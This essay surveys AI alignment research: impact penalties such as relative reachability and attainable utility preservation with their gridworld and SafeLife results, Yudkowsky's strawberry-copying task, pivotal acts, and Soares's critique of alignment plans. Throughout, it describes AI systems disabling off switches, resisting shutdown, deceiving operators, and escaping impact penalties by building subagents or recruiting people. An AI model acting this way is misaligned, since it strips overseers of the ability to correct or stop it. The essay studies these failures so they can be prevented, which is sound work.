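For the second choice, Krakovna and colleagues look at which states of the world the agent could still bring about. They write R(s; x) for how easily the agent can get from state *s* to state *x*. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there, and it can fall a little with every step the journey takes. The obvious penalty is 1 − R(s; s′), where s′ is the baseline. But this reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all the states in the world:

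d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state *x*. Suppose the world contains only two vases, each whole or broken, and count a state as reachable if the agent can get there in any number of steps. With both vases whole, the agent can reach all four states. If it breaks one, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, so the penalty is 0.75.

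The measure therefore rises with the amount of damage, but not in proportion to it. In a world of 100 such vases, breaking the first still adds 0.5, and breaking the other 99 adds less than 0.5 in total. The tenth vase adds about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about, perhaps learned from human feedback.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), the agent has its real task and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each auxiliary goal *i*, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect if it took action *a* now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The agent maximises:

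R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the reward for the real task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Turner and his co-authors reason that breaking a vase makes every goal that involves vases harder to achieve, so an agent that stays able to pursue many random goals will probably also stay able to pursue the goal its designers should have given it.

AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. The penalty on gains matters when an agent is about to be switched off. Hiding in the factory would leave the agent able to do more than if it stayed put, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding.

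However, the formula can underestimate delayed effects. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, and each step counts 0.996 times as much as the one before. Disabling the off switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. If the agent does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, which is worth 249. The difference is only 1, although being shut down would lose the agent nearly all of those points. Turner and colleagues fix this by comparing the results after the agent does nothing for several more steps.

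They tried several versions on five gridworlds, which are tiny worlds made of squares. The agent should avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
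| AUP, looking ahead | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, without looking ahead | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, never-acted baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

Each change to the method caused the failure that the theory predicts. The results are weaker evidence about whether goals are a better basis for measuring change than states. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalized gains. Krakovna and colleagues found that both measures worked in their sushi, vase and crate worlds with the step-by-step baseline.

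These were demonstrations in worlds built to show particular mistakes. Krakovna and colleagues gave the agents a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. To set the strength of each penalty, the researchers tried eight values and kept the one that did best on a hidden measure of what the designers wanted, but nobody would have such a measure for a new kind of accident.

### Green cells in SafeLife

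*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, a set of puzzles built on the Game of Life. The paper concluded that side effects were a "large and unsolved problem" and that measures like AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP on these puzzles. The agent earned points for building grey cells in marked places or for removing red ones. The boards also contained patterns of green cells, which did not affect the reward. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

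A board has billions of possible states, too many for the agent to learn to pursue dozens of random goals, so Turner and his co-authors used only one. They let the agent wander at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress what the agent saw into a single number, which became the auxiliary goal. The agent spent the next million steps learning to pursue this goal and the last 3.9 million learning its real task with the AUP penalty. The table compares this agent with one trained by the same method without a penalty.

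| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, few green patterns | 28% | higher |
| Build grey cells, more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build grey cells while other cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

Surprisingly, AUP protected the green cells using a number with no designed connection to them. Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying a pattern makes many different goals harder, so the effect on nearly any single goal is some indication of the damage. They also tried penalising the agent for every cell that differed from the start. This protected the green cells better than AUP in two of the three tasks where nothing moved by itself, though the agent earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned no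 reward, which again shows the weakness of the starting-state baseline.

In the main comparison, each agent was trained and tested on the same eight boards. A smaller trial on endless new boards also showed fewer side effects, with little loss of reward. The penalty doesn't prevent accidents while the agent is still learning. The results with four and eight auxiliary goals surprised Turner and colleagues, because more goals had meant fewer side effects in the gridworlds.

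When they raised the penalty to five times its usual strength, the agent became more cautious. At higher values it stopped moving entirely, so it passed the do-nothing test but did nothing useful. In 2019 Turner and his co-authors had suggested that designers start with a strong penalty and weaken it until the agent does something useful. Naiff and Goel object that there may be no penalty at which the agent is both useful and safe. Suppose a safe plan earns 1 point with an impact of 4, and a harmful plan earns 1.2 points with an impact of 5. If the penalty is between 0.2 and 0.25 points per unit of impact, the agent picks the safe plan. But if the harmful plan's impact is only 4.5, the agent goes straight from doing nothing to doing harm when the penalty falls below about 0.27. The people adjusting the penalty might not notice if the harm comes later and only the agent can foresee it.

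### Learning which changes matter

According to Naiff and Goel, Charlie Griffin and colleagues proposed in 2022 to penalize the agent at each step for any increase in its distance from the baseline, and to reward it equally for any decrease. If the distance goes from 0 to 3, then to 5 and back to 2, the penalties are 3, 2 and −3, ignoring discounts for later steps. They add up to 2, the final distance. The robot can now open a door and close it again with no net penalty. But if the baseline is never having acted, the robot is also rewarded for putting the vase back on the belt.

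In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner recast the problem as a game between a person and an AI. The AI doesn't know its objective until the person reveals it. To do well, the AI has to stay able to serve a range of plausible objectives. This gives it a reason to avoid side effects without anyone having to list them, but somebody still has to decide which objectives are plausible.

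Designers face the same kind of decision if they measure the world directly. One proposal in the review tracks billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalises the AI if they differ from what it would have expected in its absence. The choice of features matters greatly. An AI might calculate that its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If impact were measured by the mass moved, that shift would count as far larger than killing everyone.

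Naiff and Goel suggest training AI systems on people's judgments of how large a change is. They expect people to agree about this more than about what is good, and point out that Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland a major event. Where people disagree, the AI could use the highest estimate. Teaching an AI these judgments seems easier than teaching it all of human values, and if the AI overestimated an impact, it would only be too cautious. But Naiff and Goel warn that a model may learn to manipulate whatever checks its impact.

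### Getting another agent to do it

An AI can also keep its measured impact low by relying on other agents. According to Arbital, Armstrong noticed that this can happen when two AIs share a job and each would take over if the other stopped. Suppose each AI has to paint 500 of 1,000 cars. If either took the null action, the other would paint all 1,000, so each calculates that its own work makes almost no difference. Together they still change 1,000 cars, and they would overlook any damage from the work in the same way. An AI working alone could get the same result by first building a backup that would do the job if it stopped.

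Armstrong later found a more general problem with penalties that measure the agent's own abilities. As Naiff and Goel describe it, AUP penalises an agent for becoming more powerful, but the agent can build a subagent, a second agent that shares its real goal and does not take its orders. The subagent's powers are not the first agent's own, so they don't count as a gain. If the subagent also leaves the first agent able to do exactly what it could do before, there is no loss to penalise either. The penalty might still apply to building the subagent, but Naiff and Goel report that this restriction is loose. The agent could also avoid the penalty by persuading a person to do the work.

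Subagents don't help an agent avoid a penalty on losing abilities, so the objection doesn't apply to relative reachability in its original form. But that penalty doesn't stop the agent from gaining power, and a powerful enough agent can make huge changes while keeping all its options open. A penalty on changes to features of the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, applies no matter who causes the change. Turner, who designed AUP partly so that agents would accept being switched off, wrote in his thesis that he had no approach that reliably prevents an AI from seeking power.

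## Copying a strawberry and then stopping

Unlike filling a cauldron, Yudkowsky's strawberry task is beyond any person or existing machine. An AI has to place two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cellular level but not the molecular level, and do nothing else. The strawberries themselves aren't needed. The task is meant to test whether people could get one very difficult result from a superintelligence without also getting things they never asked for.

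### Where the task came from

The earliest dated statement that is easy to trace comes from the writer Sam Harris's interview with Yudkowsky in the podcast episode *AI: Racing Toward the Brink* (Harris, 2018), dated 6 February. MIRI posted a transcript, *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI”* (2018), three weeks later. In it, Harris asks whether Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people, could solve the alignment problem. Yudkowsky answers that a clever English sentence about being nice addresses the wrong part of the problem. He thinks that getting an AI to make two strawberries with matching cells and put them on a plate, without destroying the universe, would already be "90% of the work, if not 99%".

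He uses these percentages, which he doesn't calculate, to express his view that the hard part is getting a very capable AI to pursue any chosen goal at all, and that choosing a good goal is a small problem by comparison. Strawberries are a suitable example because they raise no moral dilemmas.

"Without destroying the universe" is a weaker condition than "do nothing else", the wording Soares used four years later. An AI that made the strawberries and then seized every laboratory in Europe would meet the first condition but not the second. Yudkowsky probably intended the stricter one, since he also speaks of a mind that does a particular thing "and just that thing".

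Yudkowsky had used other errands before. His *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016) is about how to build an AI that can paint all cars pink without filling every part of the universe it can reach with pink cars. An undated Arbital tutorial, *identify goal concept*, uses the simpler request "just give Sally a strawberry", where the difficulty is conveying what a strawberry is well enough that Sally doesn't get a plastic or poisonous one. Painting cars takes a lot of labour and Sally's strawberry could come from a shop, so neither errand clearly requires an AI to invent anything.

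### What each part of the task demands

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares explained what he thought each part of the task would show. The AI must be very capable to copy the cells. If it makes strawberries rather than something else, its developers have shown that they can direct it. If it then does nothing else, either it is corrigible or it has learned a delicate human idea of what counts as inaction.

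| What the AI does | Very capable? | Directed? | Stops? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the plate empty | No sign of it | No sign of it | Yes, but so would a rock |
| Invents the biotechnology and uses it to make diamonds | Yes | No | No |
| Makes the strawberries, then surrounds them with fortresses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Makes the strawberries, then cures malaria without being asked | Yes | Yes | No |
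| Makes the strawberries and stops | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Like the robot that keeps pouring water, the AI in Yudkowsky's example might build fortresses to become slightly surer that the strawberries had reached the plate. He also expects the AI would find it convenient to prevent anyone from switching it off and to build other superintelligences to help it.

The more detailed the copy must be, the more ability the task needs. A careful grower could supply two strawberries that look and taste alike. According to the MIRI transcript, Yudkowsky asked for matching cells because this is clearly physically possible but would require the AI to invent sophisticated biotechnology. If a strawberry had ten million cells and a machine got each one wrong with a probability of one in a million, it would make about ten mistakes per berry, and only about one berry in 22,000 would have none.

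Yudkowsky doesn't say why he excludes molecules, but the likely reason is that nobody could be sure a molecular match was possible. The water molecules in a strawberry move all the time, so two berries that matched exactly at one moment would differ at the next. If an AI failed to match them, the laws of physics might be the reason, so we would learn nothing about alignment from the failure.

Soares doubts that it would help to first train an AI to make things and stop in many easier settings. To explain why, he describes an imaginary company called OpenMind. Its AI follows instructions in video games, lets certain characters remove it from a game, and avoids stripping the landscape bare in *Minecraft*. It also answers moral questions well. OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities start to extend far beyond its training (the sharp left turn), and it begins to resist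 shutdown and deceive its operators.

Soares argues that many different tasks teach an AI the same lessons about thinking accurately, much as counting apples and counting sheep both teach arithmetic, but that no similar pressure pushes its goals towards the ones its developers wanted. Once the AI can reason about its situation, it can recognise that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, and this works against whatever it learned about shutting down without resisting.

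A reader of the essay asked why an AI should learn to pursue goals consistently before, or at about the same time as, it becomes superhuman at science. Soares may be right that the two have a common structure, but the rates matter. Matter and energy are equivalent, but making even a little matter takes a great deal of energy. Anyone who concluded before the Industrial Revolution that plentiful energy would soon let people make large amounts of matter would have been wrong. Similarly, an AI might learn enough biology to copy a strawberry long before it had any settled aim worth protecting from its operators. If so, developers could pass the test without solving the problem Soares has in mind. He uses an analogy with human evolution to argue that the two should arrive together, but he doesn't estimate the rates.

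### A stand-in for a pivotal act

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that once one group can build an AI able to destroy the world, others will soon be able to as well. In Yudkowsky's best case, there are three months to two years when only a few groups have such an AI, and all of them hold back from making it more powerful. Somebody has to use that time to carry out a pivotal act, a single large action that would stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world.

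His usual example is building tiny machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air and melt every GPU, the chips that developers use to train AI. He says he doesn't plan to do this. He thinks a different act would be easier to align but just as politically unacceptable, and he uses the GPU example to show how much power an act would need.

In 2022 a MIRI employee wrote that the strawberry task seemed similar, in both difficulty and kind, to the pivotal acts he found most promising. His examples of the work involved included building a microscopic factory, a machine that scans brains so that computers can run them, or better computing hardware. An AI doing one of these jobs would have to invent new technology, finish the job and not start another, but it wouldn't need to know what makes a life go well. Arbital's article on task-based AI suggests that finding a safe way to do one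 well-chosen task might be simpler than identifying everything people value.

The match is inexact because the strawberries can stay in one room, while the chip-melting machines would have to work all over the world and affect nothing except chips. Yudkowsky says this would take a great deal of extra alignment work because the open world contains so many complicated details. A pivotal act also has to change the world enormously, so "do nothing else" can't mean "change very little", as it can for strawberries. Passing the strawberry test would give developers good evidence about jobs in a closed laboratory, but weaker evidence about the chip-melting machines.

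One critic objected that the whole strategy amounts to designing an AI that can take over the world without killing anyone, then trusting flawed people with that power while they decide how to use it. He would rather work out in advance how to build an AI that acts on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's name for what people would want if they knew more and had thought more carefully. The MIRI employee answered that an AI built to carry out CEV takes just as much control of the world and leaves people less time to choose its direction. He expected getting CEV right to take decades of experience with advanced AI, and thought such AI might be only 8 or 25 years away.

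Another researcher questioned whether the strawberry task is the easier of the two. They argued that "what this agent wants" might have a short mathematical definition, while the word "undesirable" in "put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" hides a great deal of complexity. The difficulties with impact measures support the point about side effects. Yudkowsky replied that people can give an AI examples of their preferences only in situations they understand, and that a very intelligent AI will have options far outside those situations. It could also fool the people judging its work, or disassemble them. He thought that training an AI to act on CEV would be much harder than training it to be corrigible.

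The MIRI employee conceded that a limited task might not be strictly easier than CEV. He relied more on an argument about time, since he couldn't imagine anyone getting CEV to work within a year or two of building the first general AI. That seems a better argument than comparing the difficulty of two problems nobody has solved.

### An AI that cares too much to stop

Turner, whose recipe for a diamond-making AI appeared earlier, thinks the strawberry task may be harder than the alignment that people need. He suspects that even an AI with good values would fail. About 1.8 people die every second, so roughly 155,000 would die while the AI spent a day only looking after its strawberries. An AI that cared about people would want to help them and to prevent the disaster that some other, misaligned AI might cause.

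Yudkowsky had noticed a related problem with Asimov's laws, one of which says that a robot must not let a person come to harm through inaction. Following an order always carries some tiny chance of leaving a person to come to harm, so a robot that gave this law absolute priority would never follow orders.

Soares would probably accept that a kind AI could fail the task, since it tests for corrigibility and not kindness. But Turner's point affects the comparison with a pivotal act, because an AI that cared about people might willingly carry out an act that saved them all. It would fail only the instruction to stop afterwards, and if its values were good enough, people might not need it to stop. MIRI's case for the instruction assumes that the first powerful AI's values will be at least slightly wrong, which would make it extremely dangerous for the AI to act on them without permission. Anyone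 who thinks developers can get the values right has less reason to insist that the AI stop.

Turner also argues that it would be very hard to raise a person who wanted little except to duplicate one strawberry, even for someone who deeply understood human motivation. He expects the values of trained AI systems to develop in a broadly similar way. He would rather researchers studied how to make an AI that cares about dogs, because people care about dogs, which shows that intelligent beings can have that goal.

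He also doubts that a trained mind would stop after one success. An AI learning to solve mazes might first learn to walk towards a red exit when it sees one, then to plan several moves ahead when the exit is close. These habits would start working again in the next maze. Similarly, if an AI's habits of thought led it to breed one puppy, Turner expects the same habits to produce a plan for a second. The AI would then notice that it can't breed the second puppy if somebody switches it off.

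But an AI could copy a strawberry without a lasting wish for strawberries. Harms's corrigible AI, for example, would make two because its operators asked for two, then stop because nobody had asked for more. This answers the worry about strange goals, but it depends on developers being able to train corrigibility. That training has the same problem with habits, since an AI that learned to help its operators in thousands of tasks might start looking for more ways to help.

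When another reader asked why the task wouldn't have a solution, Turner said he meant that it wouldn't have a reasonable one, that is, one no harder to find than a way of aligning an AI for a pivotal act. He called his reasons intuitions and said he had never tried to explain them. They make it plausible that stopping is an unnatural result of ordinary training, but they don't show that developers couldn't train for it deliberately.

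### How much is "nothing else"?

Another commenter found the task confusing because it seemed to have no boundary. Making a strawberry changes other things, since the atoms have to come from somewhere. Even if the AI did all its research in a simulation, its computers would use energy, and somebody would have to synthesise DNA or build equipment to turn the results into fruit. The commenter also doubted that "identical at the cellular level" had a scientific meaning. Two cells could have the same type and position but differ slightly in size, and the task doesn't state how much they may differ.

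The MIRI employee replied that Yudkowsky couldn't have meant that no other atom may move. People could put everything the AI needs in a room, or in a football stadium if a room is too small. The AI would pass if it made the strawberries there without having a large direct effect on the world outside or deliberately steering the world indirectly.

This gives a sensible boundary for most cases, since it allows warm air to leave the building but doesn't allow a new government. But someone still has to define "large" and "deliberately" well enough for a superintelligence, which is the same difficulty that impact measures face. If the AI persuades a technician to change careers while ordering more sugar, people might disagree about whether it steered the world.

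In a separate discussion, the same employee suggested controlling what an AI thinks about instead of measuring what it changes. The AI might consider only a particular region, such as a cube of five cubic feet, or only objects smaller than 10 micrometres. An AI that never thinks about people couldn't plan to deceive them, and developers wouldn't have to define "impact". He said he didn't know what research would make this possible, since it requires controlling an AI's thoughts, not just its outputs.

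Another participant pointed out that an AI could ignore the outside world and still affect it. If it worked extremely hard on one cubic metre, it might release as much waste heat as a nuclear explosion. The employee agreed that this would be frightening if the AI were as intelligent as physics allows, but he had in mind a much weaker system, perhaps in Antarctica or on the Moon, with people monitoring it for toxic waste and other hazards. These precautions would deal with the heat, but they would also turn the strawberry task into a containment problem, with the usual doubts about whether containment would work.

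One commenter pointed out that even the correct solution involves some instrumental convergence, because the AI would have to collect resources, set up experiments and gather general knowledge about copying strawberries. Another commenter accepted this, but thought that an aligned AI should either copy the strawberry within a fixed budget of resources or apologise and say that it can't. With a budget, an operator can refuse an AI's request for three more laboratories, provided the AI reports its spending honestly.

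### Making coffee instead

The commenter who couldn't find the boundary preferred a different test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A simple robot enters a home it has never seen and makes coffee with whatever it finds there. People could easily check whether anything had changed outside the house. The commenter argued that if Yudkowsky was right about alignment, doing this reliably should be just as difficult for the robot.

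The MIRI employee disagreed, because the robot could be far less intelligent than a strawberry-copying AI. People also understand every step of making coffee. They can watch the robot, tell whether it has done well, and attach a camera and steer it by remote control. None of this would work with biotechnology that the AI had just invented and that its operators didn't understand.

Most of the disagreement disappears once we separate the task from the AI that does it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has remarked that a machine can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, so even this task gives a sufficiently intelligent robot a reason to resist shutdown. A superintelligence sent to make coffee would raise most of the same problems as one sent to copy strawberries. But making coffee doesn't require a superintelligence, and a weak robot may leave the neighbours alone only because it can't harm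 them. An AI able to copy strawberries would also be able to harm the neighbours, so inability couldn't explain why it left them alone.

One advantage of the coffee test is that engineers can run it. They could learn whether a household robot breaks cups, opens private letters or ignores someone who tells it to stop. That is useful to know, but a good result would give them little information about an AI that could outwit its owner.

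### A century of laboratory work

All this assumes that copying a strawberry requires a superintelligence. The LessWrong user faul_sname has argued that it might take only an enormous amount of ordinary laboratory work. In faul_sname's view, people already know roughly what to do, and the work is hard because it involves learning millions of small facts about strawberries.

Under this plan, researchers would first find a way to preserve the plate, since the project might last for decades or centuries. They would then obtain two genetically identical fertilised ovules (the parts of a flower that become seeds). Some plants naturally produce several embryos in one seed. Failing that, researchers could cross two parents that each carry two matching copies of every gene, so all their offspring would be genetically identical.

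Next the researchers would grow the fruit away from the plant. Biologists have already done related work with tomatoes, though faul_sname expects little of it to carry over. The researchers would also remove every gene a strawberry can do without and grow the berries in the dark, in microgravity and at a constant temperature, so that conditions vary as little as possible. The cells might divide only when the researchers shone a light on them. After enough debugging, two berries grown the same way should come out the same. faul_sname guesses this would take a thousand people a hundred years.

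A critic replied that small differences would grow out of control. Suppose a berry grows from one cell by repeated doubling. It would reach ten million cells after about 23 rounds, and a fault in one of the eight cells present after the third round would affect about an eighth of the fruit. No fixed recipe could prevent every such fault, so the critic thought something inside the berry would have to correct its growth along the way.

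faul_sname agreed that researchers would need constant corrections. They might supply a growth hormone in an inactive form and release it with light at exact points, to adjust the size, shape and direction of individual cells. faul_sname also expected to discover that parts of the plan wouldn't work, and hoped that the failures would suggest better ones. That is how much of biology proceeds, but it means that the thousand people and hundred years are little more than a guess. The critic found it wild to treat the problem as routine work for graduate students, and suggested that anyone who could do it could probably also mass-produce people with identical cells. On faul_sname's account that wouldn't follow, because much of what the researchers learned would apply only to one species of strawberry, or even to one set of genes.

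If faul_sname is right, developers could complete the task without using an AI that people can't supervise. They could divide the work into small jobs, have ordinary AI systems do them, and check each result before starting the next. No single system would need the ability or the freedom to take over a laboratory. Making two matching strawberries this way would show that the developers could manage a large project, but not that they could direct a superintelligence or get it to stop. The project would also stretch the meaning of "nothing else", since a thousand researchers and an orbiting greenhouse would extend beyond a football stadium.

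Adding a deadline would restore much of the original difficulty. The strawberry task has none, but a pivotal act does, because Yudkowsky allows at most two years before other groups catch up. The plan requires 100,000 years of one person's work. A million AI systems working at human speed could do that in about five weeks, if they could divide the work perfectly and the plants could keep up. Checking their work might then take longest. A thousand checkers would need a year if each hour of checking covered a hundred hours of AI work, but ten years if it covered only ten. In that case, developers in a hurry would have to accept results that nobody had examined.

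Checking every step may not be enough either. People could confirm that an enzyme does what the AI said it would and still miss what it makes possible in combination with forty others. In its work on the diamond in the vault, ARC raises another problem, which is that explaining a prediction to people can take far more computation than making it. An AI might know that a certain sequence of light pulses will correct a berry's growth but have no explanation short enough for anyone to follow. The checkers would then have to judge the AI by its results, by growing the berry and seeing whether the pulses worked.

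faul_sname expects Yudkowsky had something more like science fiction in mind, perhaps a machine that prints living tissue, and says only that patient work could also solve the problem as he worded it. That seems fair. It also suggests that people will remain useful for some time if most hard problems turn out to need this kind of work. Whether a pivotal act would is harder to say, since Yudkowsky hasn't said which one he has in mind.

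## How the tests are used to judge alignment plans

Shortly after he explained the strawberry task, Soares used simple tasks to judge other researchers' alignment work. His essay *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) covers about a dozen lines of work. For most of them, he asks whether the work would help keep an AI aimed at a chosen goal through a sharp left turn, when its abilities suddenly extend to many new fields, and he usually concludes that it would not.

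### Diamonds, strawberries and truth

Soares thinks making diamonds is easier than copying a strawberry, for two reasons. A diamond maximiser never has to stop or accept correction, so its developers don't need to make it corrigible. "Diamond" is also a simpler concept than "strawberry" or "identical cells".

Soares thinks truthfulness is a harder goal to give an AI than making diamond, because whether an answer is truthful depends on how the AI communicates and what its operators come to believe. Suppose a vault's owner asks whether the diamond is inside, and the AI says yes, knowing that a thief will take it in ten minutes. The answer is accurate, but it leaves the owner wrongly believing the diamond is safe. Developers would have to decide which omissions are honest and which ways of translating the AI's unfamiliar concepts into human terms are manipulative. Soares adds that they would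 still have to make the truthful AI corrigible.

This ranking gives him a quick way to challenge a plan. If developers say they can keep a superintelligence truthful, he can ask how they would keep one pursuing diamond. If they don't know, they probably don't know how to keep one truthful either, and the vagueness of the word "truth" has hidden this.

The diamond challenge works only if a method for getting an AI to pursue human values would also work for the easier goal of maximising diamond. One reader doubted this, because researchers might find a reliable way for an AI to learn what people value without finding a short way to specify diamond. To get a diamond maximiser, they might have to repeat the learning process with a different target, such as an imaginary person who wanted only diamonds.

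Turner also thought the strawberry task was much harder, but he didn't judge how hard a goal was by how simple its concepts were. He expected an AI that makes lots of diamonds to be a little harder to build than one that makes lots of dogs, although a dog is much more complicated than a diamond.

### Four plans and their authors

Soares presents most of the plans as short dialogues with imagined speakers named after real researchers. He warns that the speakers are not the real people, and that he has probably misunderstood some plans or made them sound more foolish than they are. He showed a few of the dialogues to the researchers, but this delayed the essay, so he published most of them without asking. One reader said they would have been embarrassed to publish criticism of imaginary paraphrases instead of quotations. The complaint is fair, and some of the researchers said he had misrepresented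 them.

The imagined Owen Cotton-Barratt proposes training AI systems to be truthful, then asking them whether they are plotting to deceive anyone and how to fix it. Soares asks how developers would make the systems truthful and keep them truthful after the sharp left turn. The plan would help only if truthfulness were more likely than other goals to survive, and Soares had seen Cotton-Barratt argue for this only when Soares prompted him in person. Soares concludes that the plan assumes the hard problem is already solved.

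The real Cotton-Barratt replied that he had never meant his work on truthful AI to solve that problem. He hoped that institutions for checking AI systems' truthfulness would leave society better prepared, and that the subject would attract people who weren't yet thinking about alignment. He couldn't see the hard part clearly and worried that attacking it too early would produce work that missed the point. He wrote that Soares could criticise him for choosing another problem, but not for misunderstanding this one. He thus largely accepted Soares's verdict, disputing only the suggestion that researchers who choose other work have overlooked something.

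Soares imagines Ryan Greenblatt describing three systems for eliciting latent knowledge, the method meant to reveal whether the diamond is still in the vault. The first is the AI in training. The second reads what the first knows and warns when it begins to contemplate deception. The third uses this information to draw out the bad behaviour so that training can remove it.

Soares expects the plan to run into trouble as soon as the AI's abilities jump. The AI may have gained its new abilities by thinking and learning for itself, so another round of training may not fix the problem quickly. Its concepts may also become unreadable. He compares this to scanning animals' brains throughout evolution. A scientist might learn to interpret the visual system of one mammal after another, then find the tools nearly useless once humans start reasoning about abstract mathematics. If the system that interprets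 the AI's thinking does keep up, it must have become very capable too, and developers then have to keep that system truthful. He concludes that the plan fails to address the problem because it assumes that abilities grow mainly through slow, steady training.

One of the people working on the vault problem objected that they don't plan to ask an AI whether it is being deceptive, because the AI might not know. They want reliable answers to a narrower set of questions, enough to judge whether an action's consequences are good. They intend the method to help developers decide what to reward, whereas the sharp left turn is mostly about whether an AI comes to want what developers reward.

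Christiano disagreed with Soares about how to find the hard part of a problem. He prefers to take the most serious difficulty he can describe concretely, try to solve it, and learn from the attempt. He would have taken the sharp left turn more seriously as a general obstacle if researchers had looked at many plausible approaches, seen why each failed, and then introduced the idea to explain what the failures had in common. Wentworth objected that stating the problem concretely might be the hard part. Christiano answered that he didn't require a formal statement, only examples of where a particular approach fails. That is a reasonable request, but Soares's review mostly doesn't meet it, because he gives his overall impressions of the plans without fully arguing for them.

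The imagined Eric Drexler would divide dangerous work among separate AI services, none of which has its own goals for the future. For the strawberry task, one service might compare genomes while another controls the lights in a greenhouse. Soares expects this to fail, either because the services are too limited to matter or because one of them contains enough general intelligence to raise the whole alignment problem again. He also expects someone else's undivided AI to destroy the world before people using services can prevent it. He says Drexler is trying to avoid the hard problem, and he welcomes that as an extra precaution but doesn't count it as an attempt to solve the problem.

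This verdict depends more on a forecast than on a flaw in the design. The century-long strawberry project divides the work into jobs that people can check, and Soares gives no argument that every useful project must include a step too large for people to check. His point about a faster competitor is stronger, because dividing the work carefully takes time.

Soares judges Wentworth's natural abstractions programme the most favourably of the four. The imagined Wentworth suspects that useful concepts have a common format determined by the world. Researchers who understood the format could find a concept like diamond inside an AI and perhaps select it as the AI's goal. Soares says this addresses the actual problem, because it is meant to work on a mind that has already grown beyond its training. But he doubts it will succeed, because he doesn't believe concepts are natural enough.

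The essay's editor, Rob Bensinger, asked why Drexler's idea of a special language for AI services didn't deserve the same credit. Soares answered that Drexler wanted a language limited enough to keep the components safe, whereas Wentworth wanted to understand even an alien mind. In the essay's dialogue, the imagined Wentworth had admitted that he now spent most of his time trying to describe human values. The real Wentworth denied this, saying that the subject had come up in one conversation and that he was mainly studying how trained systems represent abstractions and how these match structures in the world. He wanted claims he could test on existing systems and theorems that would extend to new ones. By Soares's own standard, this made the real programme better than the imagined one.

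Another commenter was more pessimistic than Soares about natural abstractions. The commenter argued that even if two minds must share a concept, each may store it in any of many equally natural formats. Researchers would need to know which format the AI used before they could access the concept.

Soares concludes that about three approaches supported by MIRI attack part of the hard problem, as do natural abstractions and perhaps the most ambitious attempts to understand the inside of AI systems. He thinks two more might help a little if somebody else solved the main problem, and that at least nine avoid the problem or assume it away.

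He points out that MIRI funds, or has offered to fund, nearly everyone whose work he thinks would help if it succeeded. This explains why MIRI does so well in the tally, but it also means the tally is not independent evidence that MIRI chose well.

Soares would feel more hopeful about a hundred fairly unrelated research programmes, even if he expected each to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that each independently has a 2% chance of success. With five programmes, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. With a hundred, it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. But programmes that share a mistaken assumption would tend to fail together.

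### Why abilities might outrun goals

Most of these verdicts depend on the claim that a capable AI's abilities will extend to new situations further than its alignment does. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes (2025) quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that a false belief about the world makes an AI's predictions fail, so training corrects it, while a wrong goal may cause no failure during training. For example, if every practice corridor has a diamond at the end, a robot that wants to reach the end of corridors gets as much reward as one that wants diamonds. But a robot that wrongly believes a door opens inwards gets stuck, and training corrects the belief.

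Soares and Yudkowsky support the claim with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly their success at passing on genes through children and other relatives. It gave them hunger and sexual desire, which served that end well enough at the time. When humans became intelligent enough to understand genetic fitness, they didn't adopt it as their goal, as their use of birth control shows. But their abilities did extend to new tasks such as landing on the Moon, even though natural selection had never selected for skill at rocket engineering.

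The imagined Vivek Hebbar objects that training teaches an AI what to do as well as how to do it. If developers could correctly score every outcome, they could keep training until the AI was both capable and aligned. Soares replies that much of the AI's ability will come from outside this training, just as people get many of their abilities from culture and textbooks rather than from their genes. He argues that knowledge gained this way makes the AI more capable without bringing its goals closer to the developers'.

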